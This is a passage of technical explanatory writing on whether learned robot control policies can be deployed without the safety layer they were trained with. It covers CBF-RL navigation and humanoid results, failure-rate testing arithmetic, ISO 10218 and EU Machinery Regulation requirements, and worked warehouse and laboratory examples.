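An engineer who has trained a policy with a safety layer may want to switch the layer off before deploying the robot. This reduces computation, leaves one fewer component to maintain, and avoids the failures that a poor layer causes, such as the thrashing that Mohnot and colleagues saw in a humanoid. But the policy must then be safe by itself, which a good record with the layer on does not show.

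### The case for switching it off

The best reason to leave a layer out at run time is that the real robot may lack information that the simulator has. In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues correct actions with a barrier function during training and run the finished policy without correction. A humanoid climbing stairs can trip when its toe hits the next step, so for that task the barrier function measured the distance from the moving foot to the step. The simulator could calculate this distance, but the real robot climbed without sensing the terrain, so a layer running on it could not have done so. The policy could still learn to judge from the robot's own joints and movement when to lift a foot and how high.

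Yang and colleagues give two more reasons. Humanoids have little computing power to spare, and their policy has to choose an action every 20 milliseconds. They also say that noisy estimates of the robot's state make a layer hard to use on hardware, whereas a policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations.

Saving computation is a weak reason to leave out their own layer, whose closed-form correction takes only a few multiplications. It is a much stronger reason to leave out a layer that plans ahead, such as Shield-Loco, which needed about a quarter of a second for three rounds of search. Sensor noise is only a partly convincing reason, because switching off the layer does not make the readings more accurate. An engineer can add a known sensing error to a layer's margin, but can't look up how much margin a neural network has learned to keep.

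### Learning from the corrections

During training, CBF-RL applies the closed-form correction to every proposed action $a$ and carries out the result $\tilde a$. It also adds a term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big\{0,\; \dot h(s,a) + k\,h(s)\big\} + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The first part is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest is negative when the layer changes the proposal. Suppose a policy sets a robot's speed and the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, with $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The layer allows 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, each part is about −0.3, for a total of −0.6. A proposal of 0.5 m/s or less incurs no penalty.

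The designer still has to choose a weight for this term. Yang and colleagues multiplied the term by 100 in their navigation task, where reaching the goal earned one point and hitting an obstacle lost one.

They also prove that the correction works in a simulator that moves in small time steps, although the barrier condition assumes continuous control. If $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step of length $\Delta t$, then after $n$ steps

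$$h(s_n) \ge (1 - k\Delta t)^n\, h(s_0) - \frac{\mu}{k\,\Delta t}.$$

The last term shrinks to zero as the steps become shorter, so the simulated robot can leave the safe set only slightly. The proof assumes a simple robot that moves at exactly the commanded speed. It also covers only the corrected robot, so it gives no guarantee for the policy once the correction is removed.

### What happened when the layer went off

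The navigation task tests the removal directly. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, with the start, the goal and the obstacles in new places each time. Yang and colleagues trained four policies in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of successful runs:

| Used in training | Layer on in the test | Layer off in the test |
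|---|---|---|
| Correction and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Correction only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the correction alone looked almost perfect with the layer in place, but without it did worse than a policy that had never had a layer, probably because it had learned to rely on the layer to steer. An engineer who has only seen a policy succeed with a layer therefore knows very little about how it would perform without one.

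The safety reward prevented most of this loss, but removing the layer from the full CBF-RL policy still raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. This increase is a reason to keep the layer when the robot can sense the obstacles, although Yang and colleagues describe their result as safe deployment without one.

It is also unclear how much the correction adds. With the layer off, the full method beat the safety reward alone by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 runs each. The gap was larger when training included random disturbances to the robot's speed, at 91.7% against 87.6%. The correction also kept the robot safe while it was learning, which matters when training on a real machine.

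### The humanoid trials

Yang and colleagues then ran CBF-RL policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a safety layer. A policy trained with PPO set target positions for the robot's 12 lower-body joints. In the first part of an obstacle course, a depth camera located obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders. The robot received speed commands that would have driven it into the obstacles, but it changed its speed and avoided them. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with steps 14 centimetres high.

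In a harder indoor test, the robot climbed 30-centimetre-high steps with the CBF-RL policy, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier terms. Outdoors, the robot used the CBF-RL policy to climb concrete stairs with steps of 14 and 15 centimetres and different depths and surfaces.

These trials show that a policy can transfer what it learned from a simulated layer to a real humanoid, including on stairs it can't see. They do not establish a failure rate, because Yang and colleagues report neither the number of attempts nor the number of falls. The trials also did not use people who might step into the robot's path as obstacles. Training for the stairs included a new reward for foot clearance and a penalty on foot force, so the barrier may not fully explain the robot's success on the 30-centimetre steps.

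Other learned controllers in robotics research also run without a safety layer and are protected in other ways. The Minitaur, for example, was small, could move its legs only within fixed ranges, and had someone there to pick it up. In Wu and colleagues' touchdown game against a person, the best policy without a layer had twice as many safety violations as the policy with one. A research team can accept that many violations in a supervised game, but they would be intolerable in a workplace.

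### How long a robot must run without failing

Suppose a robot fails in each run with an unknown probability $p$, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still believable at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure:

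| Rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | One robot, day and night | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 342 years | 3.4 years |

One failure during the test raises the required test time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Retraining the policy produces a new controller, so the earlier hours no longer count in full. A hundred robots in the same building also give weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they all share the same floor, lighting and few workers.

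Simulation is much faster than testing on real robots. With 4,096 simulated robots running at normal speed, three million hours of testing take about a month. But this measures the failure rate in the simulator, and a real robot may fail because of something the simulator left out, such as a glass door. Simulation is therefore good for ruling out policies that are not ready, but a poor way to confirm that a policy is safe to use without the layer.

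### Why a small layer needs less testing

With a layer, the robot causes harm only if the policy proposes a dangerous action and the layer fails to stop it. If the policy makes $\nu$ dangerous proposals per hour and the layer misses a fraction $q$ of them, the rate of harm is $\nu q$. A policy that makes one such proposal in 100 hours and a layer that misses one in 10,000 together give

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}.$$

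A tester can check each factor separately. The policy must run for 300 hours without a dangerous proposal, and the layer must handle 30,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. The tester can produce these proposals on purpose, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds each. Both tests together take under 400 hours instead of three million, although the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90%. If the layer is a few lines of code with a formula for the stopping distance, an engineer can also prove that the calculation is right and use the tests mainly for the brakes, the sensors and the computer.

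The multiplication is valid only if the layer is as reliable on the dangerous proposals that occur in use as on those in the test. Shared sensors can easily break this condition. If a camera fails to detect a person, the policy drives on because it sees a clear floor, and a layer that uses the same camera approves. Let $\beta$ be the share of dangerous proposals caused by a fault that also blinds the layer. The rate of harm becomes

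$$\nu\,\big(\beta + (1-\beta)\,q\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the robot in the example causes harm about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the rate given by the simple product. Perfecting the layer's software would hardly lower this rate, but it would fall if the layer had a separate sensor of a different type, such as a laser scanner where the policy uses cameras.

### Protective stops and research layers

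The safety layers in robotics papers differ from the safety devices on industrial machines, although both override the controller. A protective stop on a factory robot halts the robot when a sensor detects someone inside a zone, without looking for the action closest to the policy's proposal. The manufacturer builds the stop from components with known failure rates, often with two channels that check each other, and an independent body may certify it. Most research layers run as ordinary software on an ordinary computer whose failure rate nobody has calculated.

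Protective devices and quadratic programs also behave differently when they fail. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that when a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts stop or cannot start. A quadratic program that finds no solution does not by itself stop the robot. But stopping only helps if standing still is safe. A wheeled robot can brake, but a humanoid that loses motor power on stairs will fall, possibly onto someone.

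A supervisor with an emergency stop button can't replace the safety layer on a product, because the Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop only as a backup to other measures. The current standard for robot applications makes an emergency stop mandatory, according to Mitsubishi Electric. Even a quick person needs half a second to react, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels a metre in that time.

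### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both with new editions in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a shopping centre. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers integrating robots into applications and work cells.

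The standard rates the reliability of safety functions using the *performance levels* of ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. Level d, the second strictest, means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The previous edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d and category 3, a design in which a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, the new edition largely drops this rule. It lists a default level for each safety function, and the designer may use a detailed risk assessment to determine a different one.

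*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control maker KEBA, differs in describing level d with category 3 as one of three ways to meet the minimum. Another is a dangerous failure rate below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the standard. IBF Solutions refers mainly to an annex of Part 2 that is only informative, whereas IDEC, which also sells safety equipment, lists the corresponding annex of Part 1 as binding. An engineer should look up the function in the standard itself. On any of these accounts, testing a neural network in operation is not a practical way to show that it reaches the level, because demonstrating a rate of $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour would take nearly 7 million failure-free hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the design and the failure rates of the parts.

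The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer of either must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses conformity, according to the April draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission.

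It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define the term, and that most machine learning systems in use stop learning before sale. The Commission's guide should help, although it will not be legally binding. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the editors of the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

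This uncertainty affects the decision because leaving out the layer may make approval harder. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the manufacturer removes the layer and relies on the policy to brake for people, the policy arguably becomes the safety function, and the whole network may need outside assessment. If a conventional scanner and a fixed rule stop the robot, the manufacturer can avoid making the policy a safety function.

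In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems, to avoid overlaps. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the gap until then. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, and which keeps no record that could explain why. For self-evolving control systems, the Machinery Regulation already requires that the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems can be recorded and that the data remain available for a year.

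### A warehouse robot among people

A company wants to run 50 wheeled robots in a warehouse where people walk between the shelves. Each robot weighs 300 kilograms with its load and drives at up to 1.5 m/s. The policy was trained with SAC and a collision penalty, and the robots have driven for 600 hours in trials without touching anyone. The supplier proposes to ship them without a safety layer.

The company first sets the requirement. A robot of this weight can seriously injure someone who never agreed to the risk, so the company chooses a hard constraint that the robot must have stopped before any contact. The constraint applies when the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more, people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the total delay is 0.2 seconds and the distance error is at most 15 centimetres.

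The trials are far too short to show that the controller meets this requirement. After 600 hours with no contact, the true rate could still be one contact in 200 hours. If each robot works 16 hours a day, the fleet drives 800 hours a day, so there could be four contacts a day. Showing a rate of one in a million hours would take the whole fleet about ten years, with no contact and no retraining. A better penalty or a cost budget could reduce the number of contacts, but proving it would require the same test.

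The robots therefore need a mechanism that stays on. The company calculates the distance at which a robot has to start braking:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5}}_{\text{braking}} + \underbrace{\frac{1.5 \times 1.5}{1.5}}_{\text{person walking}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times (1.5 + 1.5)}_{\text{delay}} + \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{error}} = 3.0 \text{ metres}.$$

At 0.5 m/s the distance is only 1.1 metres. The robot should slow down when someone is within 3 metres and stop when they are within 1.1 metres. At the end of a row of shelves, where a person may appear just over a metre away, it should never go faster than 0.5 m/s.

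A safety-rated laser scanner and a fixed rule can do all this without the policy's cameras. If the stopping function reaches level d, the fleet should average fewer than one dangerous failure of that function in about three and a half years, and a failure would hurt someone only if they were in the way at that moment. The level does not cover people the scanner's beam misses, such as someone reaching down from a ladder, so the company still has to study how people move in the building.

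A research layer is optional once this stop is in place. A barrier function that slows the robot gently from 5 metres away could prevent many abrupt stops, and the company can judge it by the number of parcels delivered. If the company trained the policy with that layer, it should keep the layer at run time, because the navigation results show that a policy can perform badly without the layer it trained with.

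The company also has to check which rules apply. Driverless trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, so ISO 10218 may be relevant only if the robot carries an arm. CEMA, the European association for agricultural machinery, says the Machinery Regulation sets new requirements for autonomous mobile machines. The machines must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection, and the rules provide for a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop the machine. For this warehouse, the company decides to keep the certified stop on every robot and to use what the policy has learned only to reduce how often the stop is needed.

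### A small robot in a fenced laboratory

A university group has a 2-kilogram wheeled robot that drives at up to 1 m/s inside a fenced pen. Opening the pen's gate trips a switch that cuts the motor power. The group trained a policy to drive the robot between moving obstacles, and wants to know whether it can run experiments without a separate safety layer.

Nobody can be in the pen while the robot moves, so the remaining hazard is damage to the robot. At full speed it has about 1 joule of kinetic energy, compared with nearly 340 for the loaded warehouse robot. A hard crash might break a sensor mount that costs €200 and takes an afternoon to replace. Only the group bears that cost, so a limit on the average breakage rate is enough, and the group decides it can accept one breakage in 50 hours.

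To show this at 95% confidence, the group would need 150 hours without a breakage. Here it can start the experiments and count breakages instead of proving anything in advance. Ten breakages in 500 hours would cost €2,000 and take up ten afternoons. A layer with a good model of the moving obstacles could easily take an engineer a month to build and test, so the group leaves it out.

The lab keeps the cheap protections: the gate switch, a limit on motor current, an emergency stop within reach and a hard case around the battery, which could catch fire if pierced in a crash. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A robot bought from a catalogue may not qualify, and the university remains responsible for the safety of its staff either way.

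Running without a layer also gives the group better data, since every dangerous action has a visible result. If the group later wants to use the policy elsewhere, it will know how often the policy fails without a layer. But the decision depends on the fence keeping people and the robot apart. If students start stepping over the fence to reposition the robot without switching it off, or if the group replaces the robot with a 60-kilogram machine that could break through, the hazard to people returns and the group has to decide again.
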